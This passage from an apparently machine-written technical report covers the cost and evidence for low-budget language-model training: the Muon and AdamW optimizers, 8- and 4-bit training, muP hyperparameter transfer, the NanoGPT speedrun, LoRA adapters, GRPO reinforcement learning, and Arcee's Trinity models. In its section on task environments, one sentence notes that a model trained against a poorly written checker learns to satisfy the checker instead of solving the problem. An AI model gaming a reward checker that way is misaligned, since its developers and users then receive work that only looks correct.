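A smaller developer can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose it trains a model of width 4,096 on sequences of 8,192 tokens and switches to sequences of 131,072 tokens only for the last 5% of the training tokens. The long stage raises total compute by 11%, whereas training at the full length throughout would more than triple it. Replacing full attention with linear attention in three layers out of four would then save at most 17% of the total. That saving may not justify adopting a less familiar design if users will mostly send short questions. If they will send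 whole books or code repositories, the compute saved in answering them can justify it even if training takes no less compute.

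## Optimizers, number formats and hyperparameter tuning

Once a team has settled on its data and network design, it still has to choose an optimizer (the method that converts errors into parameter changes), a number format (how many bits to use for each number), and hyperparameters such as the learning rate. These choices mostly bring smaller gains than better data or a mixture of experts, but a team can get many of the gains by copying other people's code.

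### How AdamW and Muon change the parameters

The backward pass produces a gradient, which shows how much the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. An optimizer turns the gradient into an update. Most developers use AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every parameter w, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). At each step it computes

w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε) − ηλw.

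Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v gives a parameter with small but consistent gradients about as large a step as one with large gradients. But AdamW updates each parameter separately, even though most parameters belong to matrices and have a combined effect.

Muon updates each matrix as a whole. A matrix responds to certain patterns in its input, and its singular values measure how strongly it responds to each one. In a gradient, a few patterns are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon orthogonalizes the update, which makes all the singular values nearly equal, so the weaker patterns also change the model. Each step works as follows:

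1. Add the new gradient to a decaying sum of earlier ones.
2. Divide this matrix by its overall size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
3. Replace the matrix X with 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X, five times in a row.
4. Multiply the result by the learning rate and subtract it from the weights, along with weight decay.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the gradient has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). It has a singular value of 9 for the two inputs rising together and 1 for one rising while the other falls. On AdamW's first step, m/√v is simply the sign of each gradient. The optimizers then produce these updates, before the learning rate:

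| Method | Update, by rows | Inputs rising together | Inputs moving apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (5, 4), (4, 5) | 9 | 1 |
| AdamW | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon, exact | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Muon, five rounds | (0.73, −0.02), (−0.02, 0.73) | 0.70 | 0.75 |

AdamW's update contains none of the weaker pattern. Muon's formula acts on each singular value separately. The two singular values are 0.99 and 0.11 after step 2, 0.71 and 0.37 after one round of the formula, and 1.11 and 1.05 after two. Further rounds leave them between about 0.7 and 1.1. Keller Jordan and collaborators developed Muon for the code repository *Modded-NanoGPT*, where Jordan (2024) reports that the remaining variation hardly matters.

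Muon's five rounds take about 30d³ operations for a square matrix of width d, while training the matrix on a batch of B tokens takes 6d²B, so the overhead is 5d/B. At a width of 4,096, that is 2% with a batch of a million tokens but 31% with a batch of 65,536. But Muon keeps one running sum per parameter instead of AdamW's two averages, which cuts the usual 16 bytes of training memory per parameter to about 12. AdamW still updates the embeddings (the table of numbers that represents each token) and the normalization layers.

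### What the comparisons found

In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), the US start-up Essential AI compared the optimizers Muon and AdamW on web text and Python code. It trained 500-million-parameter models with 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, using more chips for the larger batches. Muon reached the same loss sooner than AdamW with every number of chips tested. In models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon to reach a loss of 3.2.

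Muon's relative advantage did not shrink as batches grew. This matters most to developers with many chips, because large batches let them spread a run over more chips and finish earlier. A team with eight GPUs usually trains with smaller batches.

Essential AI searched thoroughly for good settings at 100 million parameters, then transferred them to larger models with lighter checks. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) examined how much such tuning affects the result. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the Chinchilla amount of text. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and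 data. For six more, they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted with scale. To measure each optimizer's speed-up over AdamW, they calculated how many tokens AdamW would have needed to match its final loss.

The best optimizers all worked on whole matrices, as Muon does. They were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 times at 300 to 520 million and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At the largest size, a slightly modified AdamW did about as well as Muon. Muon's lower loss there also didn't improve benchmark scores, which averaged 67.0 against AdamW's 67.2. Extrapolating a curve fitted to the results suggests that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, but a model that size is almost six times as large as any tested.

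Earlier papers claimed twofold speed-ups for many new optimizers. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the claimed gain to badly tuned baselines. Many of those papers used the AdamW settings from OpenAI's GPT-3 for models of about 100 million parameters, and changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Giving every optimizer the same settings is also unfair, because Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with 0.1. Some papers also compared models partway through training, even though the loss curves can cross as the learning rate falls towards the end.

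Semenov and colleagues found in 2025 that two AdamW variants designed to average out noisy gradients beat Muon. Batch size may explain why their results disagree with those of Wen and colleagues. Semenov and colleagues used batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens in their most thoroughly tuned experiments, whereas Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. The smaller batches are closer to what a team with a few GPUs would use.

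Most teams fine-tune their models after pretraining, so a lower pretraining loss is not their final goal. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, pretrained nearly 600 models with 30 to 600 million parameters and ran 29,000 fine-tuning experiments. They measured how well each model learned the new task and how much of its pretraining it lost. Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss, but with enough pretraining text AdamW gave the better model after fine-tuning. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW became the better choice at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest. This ratio depended on the task, but it generally fell as models got larger.

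Li and colleagues suggest that Muon and AdamW leave a model's correct predictions with different safety margins against fine-tuning. Fine-tuning shifts the scores of all tokens a little, and a correct prediction survives if its lead over the average wrong token is large compared with the spread of the wrong tokens' scores. A lead of 6 points, for example, is safer when the wrong scores have a standard deviation of 2 than when it is 3. The ratio of lead to spread was higher for Muon with little pretraining text and for AdamW with a lot. The proof covers only one training step of a much simpler model, with plain gradient descent in place of AdamW.

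A small team should tune AdamW's learning rate first, since that can help more than switching optimizers. It has little reason to use Muon if it plans to fine-tune the model later and the model has more than about half a billion parameters. Muon is more attractive for smaller models, for large batches spread over many chips, or when memory is limited. Li and colleagues found that base models pretrained with AdamW did consistently better when they were also fine-tuned with AdamW. Their largest model had only 600 million parameters, though, so a team planning a big run should first train two small models, one with each optimizer, and compare them after fine-tuning. Moonshot used a variant of Muon for Kimi K2, which shows that the method can work with a trillion parameters but not how much compute it saved.

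### Training in 8 and 4 bits

GPUs do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits (an H100 does twice as many in 8 bits as in 16), but they round those numbers more coarsely. The most common 16-bit training format has 128 values between 1 and 2, while a common 8-bit format has eight. Ignoring sign, Nvidia's 4-bit format has only eight values in total: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

To fit numbers to such a short list, the training program divides each group of them by a shared scale before rounding. For example, dividing 12, 3 and 0.4 by 2 gives 6, 1.5 and 0.2, which round to 6, 1.5 and 0. Multiplying by 2 again restores 12 and 3, but the 0.4 has become 0. One large value can therefore cause small ones in the same group to round to zero. Nvidia's format limits this loss by giving every 16 numbers their own scale.

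Even a so-called 4-bit run keeps much of its data in longer formats:

| Data | Usual format |
|---|---|
| Master copy of the parameters | 32-bit |
| The optimizer's running averages | 32-bit, sometimes 16-bit |
| Inputs to most large matrix multiplications | 8-bit or 4-bit |
| Running sums inside those multiplications | Up to 32-bit |
| Embeddings, normalization, attention scores | 16-bit or 32-bit |

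The master copy needs the extra precision because updates are tiny. Just above 1, neighbouring 16-bit values are 0.008 apart, so ordinary rounding would erase an update of 0.0001 every time. The master copy and the two averages take up 12 of the usual 16 bytes per parameter, so 8-bit training saves time more than memory.

Training in 8 bits also saves less time than the peak rates suggest, since only the multiplications speed up. If they take 70% of each step and become twice as fast, the whole step becomes about 1.5 times as fast. Multiplications take up a smaller share of the time in small models. Training time for nanochat, a small language model that the programmer Andrej Karpathy designed for anyone to train on one server, fell from 3.04 hours to 2.91, mainly because of a switch to 8 bits. According to its documentation on Mintlify, each 8-bit step is slightly worse but enough faster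 to make the switch worthwhile overall, although training in 16 bits gives a slightly stronger model.

Larger runs give a better idea of the loss penalty. Before training V3 in 8 bits in 2024, DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two smaller models and found that the losses differed by less than 0.25%. In this report's worked example, that is at most 0.005, and making up for it would take about 10% more compute. Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in 4 bits in 2025. Its loss was about 1% above that of an 8-bit run for most of training and about 1.5% above it near the end, even though Nvidia kept the most sensitive layers in 16 bits. In the worked example, a 1.5% penalty would be 0.03, and making up for it would take about 1.7 times the compute. That would cancel most of the benefit of 4-bit training, which has twice the peak speed of 8-bit training.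 However, the two Nvidia models scored nearly the same on most benchmarks, so the harm may be smaller than the difference in loss implies.

Training in 8-bit floating point requires an H100 or newer GPU, because the older A100 has no hardware units for that format. 4-bit training requires Nvidia's Blackwell generation, such as the B200. For a team renting H100s to train a model with several billion parameters, 8-bit training is worth testing for both speed and loss. 4-bit training is harder to justify until the team can copy a recipe already tested on a similar model.

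### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

Searching for good hyperparameters at full model size is rarely practical. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* gives the example of a 3.7-billion-parameter model that took 100 hours to train on 128 of Google's TPU chips. Testing every combination of eight learning rates and eight weight decay values would have taken nearly 820,000 chip-hours. Hyperparameter transfer runs the search on a small model instead. A model with the same depth and an eighth of the width has about 1/64 of the parameters. If it is also trained on 1/64 of the text, each run takes about 1/4,096 of the compute, and all 64 runs take about 1.6% of the compute of one full-size run.

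The best learning rate normally changes with width, so a team can't simply reuse it. Each output of a matrix is a sum over all its inputs. An AdamW step moves every weight by about η, and since the moves tend to push the sum in the same direction, a layer with n inputs changes its output by about nη. Doubling the width doubles the change unless η is halved. The maximal update parameterization, or muP, which Yang and colleagues tested in 2022, applies this reasoning to every type of layer. For a model eight times as wide as the one used for tuning, the rules come to:

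| Layer | Learning rate | Spread of the initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden matrices | Divide by 8 | Divide by 2.8 |
| Output layer | Divide by 8 | Divide by 8 |

Under muP, if a model of width 256 trains best with a learning rate of 0.008, one of width 2,048 should use 0.001 for its hidden matrices and keep 0.008 for its embeddings. Essential AI showed that muP can also work with Muon.

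The rule is exact only for infinitely wide networks. In real networks, the error is roughly inversely proportional to width, so settings tuned on a very narrow model can be noticeably off for a wider one. The search also adds error because it tests only the values on a grid. Essential AI addresses both errors by searching a broad range on a small model, then a narrower range at each larger width.

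muP in this form also covers only width. Wen and colleagues found that AdamW's best learning rate, warm-up length, weight decay and batch size all shifted with model size or the amount of text. They fitted a formula for each setting to 12 tuned combinations of the two, and its predictions for a 1.2-billion-parameter model gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they could find.

Weight decay can also break the transfer. AdamW subtracts ηλw from each parameter at every step, so dividing the learning rate η by eight also makes the decay eight times weaker unless the decay coefficient λ rises to compensate. Coding mistakes can break the transfer too, such as giving a matrix the rule for the wrong type of layer. A quick test is to train models of several widths for a few steps and check that the typical size of each layer's output stays the same across widths. A team already building a scaling ladder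 can then try half and double the predicted learning rate on one of its larger models.

### How small gains accumulate in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb text as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Contestants can change almost anything except the stream of text, and must repeat runs enough times to rule out luck. The first entry was Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019.

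| Date | Time | Change behind the record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Starting point |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate and position encoding |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Faster attention over longer sequences |
| January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Merged attention matrices and other changes |
| March 2026 | 85.6 seconds | A tighter limit in the attention code |
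| October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | Hints from a lookup table |

From January 2025 to April 2026, 64 records in the contest cut the time by 57%, an average of 1.3% each, and none contributed more than 8%. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* attributes most of the time saved over the contest's history to needing fewer operations, and a smaller part to running them faster.

The latest record broke this pattern, cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 (Brunborg, 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling*). The server's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, build a table from 37 billion tokens that lists which tokens most often follow a given sequence. The model receives these tokens as hints and learns how much weight to give them. On some famous passages, the loss fell from 3.4–4.6 to below 0.2. Hints work very well for predicting text that repeats, but the contest measures only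 loss, so the result doesn't show whether they would improve a model's reasoning or its answers to new questions.

Some earlier gains carried over to a larger model. Jordan scaled the October 2024 recipe up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of everyday reasoning for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's recipe. This cut the cost by a factor of about 2.5, while the small version was then about 3.5 times as fast as its baseline. One figure measures cost and the other speed, so the difference is only weak evidence that the gain shrinks with size. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), also said that many of nanochat's improvements came from the speedrun.

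METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, attributed a factor of 6.7 in the 31-fold total speed-up to ideas imported unchanged from elsewhere, a factor of 3.0 to adapted ideas and a factor of 1.6 to new inventions. In July 2026, it estimated that each further 1% speed-up takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR interviewed two contributors about six of their records and had a language model estimate the hours behind all the others. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The estimate leaves out GPU rental and the research that inspired some of the changes, and it predates the lookup table, so it describes steady refinement better than rare breakthroughs.

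Automated research had not made these refinements cheaper by mid-2026. METR gave AI agents up to $10,000 each, mostly for GPU time, and the best two found real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents ran about 10,000 experiments on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They lowered the record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930, using 14,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $41,000 at the H100 rate. Developers have since released stronger models.

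Inventing a new improvement at $2,500 per 1% pays for itself on a single run only if the run costs more than $250,000. METR estimates that improvements cost about $200 per 1% before January 2025, when contestants mostly borrowed known techniques. At that price, an improvement pays off on any run above $20,000. Copying is therefore the better choice for a small team, but it requires reading code as well as papers. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the changes from mid-2025 had appeared only in the contest's repository. For a frontier developer, a 1% improvement on a billion-dollar run is worth $10 million, if it still works at that size.

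## Adapters and reinforcement learning on a small budget

A team that starts from a released model rarely needs to change all its parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and trains a small correction to it, called an adapter:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank r is 16, then A has 16 rows of 4,096 numbers and B has 4,096 rows of 16. Together they have 131,072 trainable numbers, 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. The constant α scales the correction. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour doesn't change until training begins. But this small correction can respond to at most 16 independent patterns in the layer's input, while full fine-tuning can change the response to all 4,096.

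Adapters save far more memory than compute. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 128 GB of memory. With an adapter, the fixed weights take 16 GB in 16-bit format and a rank-16 adapter on every matrix adds less than 1 GB, so training on short texts can fit on one 24 GB consumer graphics card. Compute falls by only about a third, because an adapter removes two of the six operations per parameter and token, the two that calculate changes to the original weights. This would reduce the cost of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 316 million tokens from $27 in the earlier example to about $18.

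### When an adapter matches full fine-tuning

The most thorough comparison is Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025. The company trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, trying several learning rates at each setting. On instruction and reasoning examples, high-rank adapters reached about the same loss as full fine-tuning in the same number of steps. Low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning at first, then fell behind as they ran out of capacity.

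The adapter capacity a dataset needs can be roughly estimated from its size. A network can store about two bits per parameter, and typical training text carries about one bit per token. Memorizing 316 million tokens would therefore take about 158 million trainable parameters, or an adapter of rank about 58 on Llama 3.1 8B. This overstates the need, because a useful model doesn't have to memorize its examples. For 20 billion tokens, the same calculation gives 10 billion parameters, more than the whole model has, so adapters are poorly suited to long continued pretraining.

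Experiments support this. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, using either about 100,000 instruction examples or 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining. According to the summary in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), adapters of ranks 16 and 64 fell short of full fine-tuning in both cases, and rank 256 caught up only on the instruction examples. Adapters did preserve more of the model's existing abilities.

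*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* also describes a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that many earlier claims of equal performance came from studies that used the same test set to choose the best checkpoint and to report its score. With separate sets for these two steps and 10 to 20 repeated runs, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. Many teams would accept that loss to train on one GPU instead of several.

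Thinking Machines found three settings that matter:

- Adapters should cover every layer. Putting them only on the attention matrices worked worse than putting them on the feed-forward networks, even with the same number of trainable parameters.
- The best learning rate is about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning.
- Very large batches hurt adapters more than they hurt full fine-tuning, and a higher rank doesn't fix this.

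For a small dataset, an adapter rank of 32 to 64 is a reasonable start. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that with 5,000 examples, the loss stopped improving noticeably at rank 64, and the loss at rank 32 was within 0.003 of that level. These tests didn't retune the learning rate for each rank or measure performance on actual tasks.

### Learning from checked attempts

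Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no example solutions, only problems whose answers a program can check. Most projects use a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Each step works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, often eight.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
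3. Subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation gives each attempt's advantage.
4. The training program makes the tokens of attempts with positive advantages more likely and those of attempts with negative advantages less likely, within a limit on how far one step can go.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct attempts get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and the wrong ones get −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it gets +2.65, so a rare success has more influence. If none or all of the attempts are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

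The share of useful groups therefore depends on how often the model already succeeds:

| Chance that one attempt is correct | Groups that give any signal | Attempts per useful group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 104 |
| 10% | 57% | 14 |
| 50% | 99% | 8 |
| 95% | 34% | 24 |

A weak base model wastes nearly all its attempts. Fine-tuning it first on example solutions, usually written by a stronger model, might raise its success rate from 1% to 10%, and each useful group would then take about a seventh as many attempts. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) recommends this especially for small models, which are bad at finding solutions by themselves, and reports that reinforcement learning then improved such a model further. *TUDUM* (2026) describes using the same order to adapt a 27-billion-parameter model to reason in Turkish.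 The team fine-tuned it with rank-64 adapters on four H200 GPUs, then started reinforcement learning on mathematics problems.

Some projects also reward the format of the answer. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) describes a setup that gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for putting the reasoning and answer in the right places. A group with no correct answers can still produce a training signal, but only for format.

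### How small the adapter can be

Each checked attempt gives the model about one bit of information, little more than whether the attempt was right. Thinking Machines calculates that 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million trainable parameters. In its tests, a rank-1 adapter matched training the full model on mathematics problems.

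Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, came to a different conclusion. They started from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1 and averaged its scores on six mathematics tests:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.5 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 |
| Full training | 44.9 |
| DoRA (adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately) | 46.6 |

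Yin and colleagues advise against standard LoRA for reinforcement learning, but the evidence is weak. All the methods in their main comparison used the same learning rate, although LoRA's best rate is usually much higher than full training's. The gap between LoRA and full training is only 2.4 points, and they treat a 2-point difference between two training algorithms as insignificant. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DoRA's lead over LoRA shrank to 0.2 points. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that variants of LoRA perform about equally well in fine-tuning once each has a suitable learning rate. A small team can use standard LoRA at a moderate rank and spend its time tuning the learning rate.

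Adapters can be much smaller still. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, shared across all layers, which controlled how fixed random matrices were combined. Reinforcement learning on these numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2. Fine-tuning on example solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Thirteen numbers can't hold much new mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed more trainable numbers.

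### Where the money goes

Reinforcement learning still takes a lot of compute when only 13 parameters are trained, because the full model has to generate every attempt. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N. If GPUs sustain a tenth as many operations per second during generation as during training, generation takes 77% of the run time. An adapter would then shorten the run by only about 8%, though it still saves memory. Unequal answer lengths add idle time if GPUs have to wait for the longest attempt to finish.

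The other large expense is the task environment, meaning the problems and the programs that check the answers. If a checker is poorly written, the model learns to satisfy the checker instead of solving the problem. Shared code can also contain mistakes. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reports removing a leak of 30% of the test tasks from AgentGym-RL, a public codebase for training models on tasks with many steps. After the fix, training cost $395 for a 3-billion-parameter model and $703 for a 7-billion-parameter one, at April 2026 cloud prices. Given five attempts per task, they scored 0.185 and 0.190, so the larger model was hardly better.

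New problems can improve a model more than additional GPU time. *RLVE* (2025) starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 20,000 H100-hours (about $59,000 at $2.95 an hour) of training on 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 hours on the same problems raised its average on six reasoning tests by 0.5 points. Switching to environments that generate new problems and adjust their difficulty raised it by 3.4 points in 1,100 hours, or about $3,200, not counting the work of writing the environments. A team with few problems can reuse them. An earlier study cited in *Learning from Less* (2026) found that up to 25 passes over the same problems worked nearly as well as fresh ones.

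### A nine-dollar reasoning model

The best-known low-cost run is *Tina* (Wang, Asilis and colleagues, 2025), which trained adapters on the same 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student that Yin and colleagues used. It used two L40S GPUs rented at about $1 an hour each. Training the best version on 7,000 problems raised its average score on six tests from 41.2 to 50.6 and its AIME 2024 score from 23.3% to 43.3%. Reproducing that version costs $9, including $1 for testing. All the experiments in the paper cost $526, which is closer to what a team would spend to get such a result for the first time.

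The gain is probably smaller than it looks. With one attempt at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the score rose from 7 correct answers (23%) to 13 (43%). Yin and colleagues gave the same starting model 32 attempts per problem and measured an average of 32.4%. Their test settings differed, but with that baseline the gain would be 11 percentage points instead of 20. Wang and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint by its scores on the tests they report, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance.

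Tina also beat several models trained in full from the same starting point, including Open-RS2, which it outscored by 50.6 to 41.6. But *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested that group of models and found no statistically significant gain from the Open-RS training. Of the models it tested that applied reinforcement learning to this student, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across the benchmarks. Tina's version of DeepScaleR averaged 48.4 and the original averaged 48.7, so the adapter did about as well as full training there.

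Weak baselines are common in this field. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning and found that most had underreported their starting models' scores. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. The 13-parameter study also has inconsistent baselines. In one experiment, training raises Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, but elsewhere the paper lists the untrained model at 88.2%. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from better formatting or different test settings.

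Training can also raise the average score while making the model's answers less varied. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, full training raised the average on AIME 2024 from 32.4% to 34.9%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 76.7% to 56.7%. The effect isn't consistent, since that share rose from 33.3% to 46.7% on AIME 2025. A drop matters most to users who generate many answers and pick the best. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that trained models attempt more questions they should decline, which a score that counts only correct answers doesn't penalize.

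Reinforcement learning also tends to make answers longer. If a model's score rises while its answers grow from 4,000 tokens to 12,000, each answer takes at least three times as much compute, so a fair comparison would let the original model write three answers and take the most common one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord, based on OpenAI's charts for o1. A hundred times more reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while a hundred times more compute for answering raised it from 20% to 80%. At that rate, matching the second gain through training would take 10,000 times more compute. Epoch AI considers the data too limited for strong conclusions, partly because the charts don't label compute amounts, and expects better training methods to have improved the returns since.

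### How returns change with more compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure these returns, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out mathematics problems that the model solved:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting score, C is the compute used so far, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Pretraining loss also approaches a floor, but in reinforcement learning the score can get close enough to its ceiling to matter on an ordinary budget.

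Different recipes have different ceilings. Calculating the model's final layer in 32 bits, for example, raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. The following illustration uses those two ceilings, a starting score of 0.30 and B = 2, and assumes that the recipe with the lower ceiling learns twice as fast:

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.52, M = 1,000 | Ceiling 0.61, M = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
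| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 4,000 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 16,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

A team that stopped at 2,000 hours would choose the recipe that does worse in a long run. That would be the right choice for its own budget, but the wrong recipe to recommend to a team with a larger one. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals with larger batches and longer answers, which slowed learning at first but led to higher final scores. Most other choices, such as how to normalize the advantages, affected how fast the model learned more than the highest score it could reach.

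Their combined recipe, ScaleRL, scaled predictably. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the score at 100,000, and the uncertainty in the ceiling, estimated from three repeated runs, was about 0.02. Small teams can't easily make such forecasts. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because the results were too irregular, and those hours were measured on GB200s, which are much faster than H100s. Even at the H100 price, 1,500 hours would use up most of a $5,000 budget before the first usable measurement. But a small team can copy the recipe, including the 32-bit final layer and the rule that drops problems the model already solves at least 90% of the time.

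These curves cover mathematics and some programming, and other tasks may behave differently. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained small game-playing networks and predicted results at up to a hundred times the compute used to fit their scaling laws. But in one of the two games, the best network size did not grow steadily with compute, and they argue that one should not expect a scaling law for an arbitrary environment. A team that builds its own environment therefore has to measure progress in that environment.

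With $5,000, or about 1,700 H100-hours, a team can reasonably expect a gain of a few points on tasks close to its training problems if it starts from a small model that already reasons fairly well. If a suitable stronger teacher is available, on-policy distillation often achieves more for the same money. Larger budgets allow longer answers, bigger batches and a wider range of environments. DeepSeek used 100,000 H800-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero. At the same hourly rate as the H100s above, that would cost about $295,000, but it was only 3.75% of the compute for pretraining.

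A team with enough GPU memory may get more from a short reinforcement-learning run on a larger open-weight model than from a long run on a small one. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, and it exceeded the 8-billion-parameter model's best performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. The comparison leaves out pretraining compute, but a team that downloads the model doesn't have to pretrain it.

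## What complete low-budget projects cost and achieved

Most of the experiments above changed one thing at a time. A team building a finished model has to combine many techniques, often without time to test each one. Arcee AI did this with Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model that it released in January 2026 and documented unusually well, including its mistakes.

### Two smaller models first

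Until mid-2025, Arcee adapted other companies' open models for business customers, using 64 H100s for training. Many customers didn't want Chinese models, and good new American ones had become rare, so Arcee decided to pretrain its own. Lucas Atkins, its chief technology officer, told Interconnects that 13 people worked on the models every day.

The team spent about two months choosing a design. It relied mainly on published research, looking for methods that another developer had already used or that had convincing test results in a paper. For example, it picked the Muon optimizer because Moonshot had just used it to train Kimi K2.

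Arcee then trained two smaller models before the large one:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Hardware and time | Routed experts used per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 512 H200s, just over 30 days | 8 of 128 |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 512 H200s, about 45 days | 8 of 128 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 2,048 B300s, 33 days | 4 of 256 |

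*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the smaller models, Nano and Mini, as steps in a scaling ladder that tested the data, design and software. But they used 6.3% of their routed experts for each token, while Large used 1.6%, so the ladder could not reveal problems that appear only in a sparser model.

Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens sampled from a 20-trillion-token mix that DatologyAI supplied, with more code, mathematics and science in the later phases. The synthetic part of the mix included about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten web pages, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. If a 3-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, as in the earlier example, the rewriting took about 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used to train Trinity Large.

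### Collapsing experts and six repairs

The first runs of Trinity Large began well, but after about a trillion tokens the router sent more and more tokens to a few experts, others collapsed, and the loss stopped falling. The team lowered the learning rate, removed weight decay from the normalization layers, and adjusted a constant that makes those layers less sensitive to rounding. Each change helped for a while before the experts collapsed again. Atkins said the first ten days went this way.

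With little time on the cluster, the team made six changes at once:

1. It replaced the rule for balancing the experts.
2. It switched from 8-bit to 16-bit multiplication.
3. It added a penalty on very large output scores.
4. It added a small penalty for imbalance within a single text.
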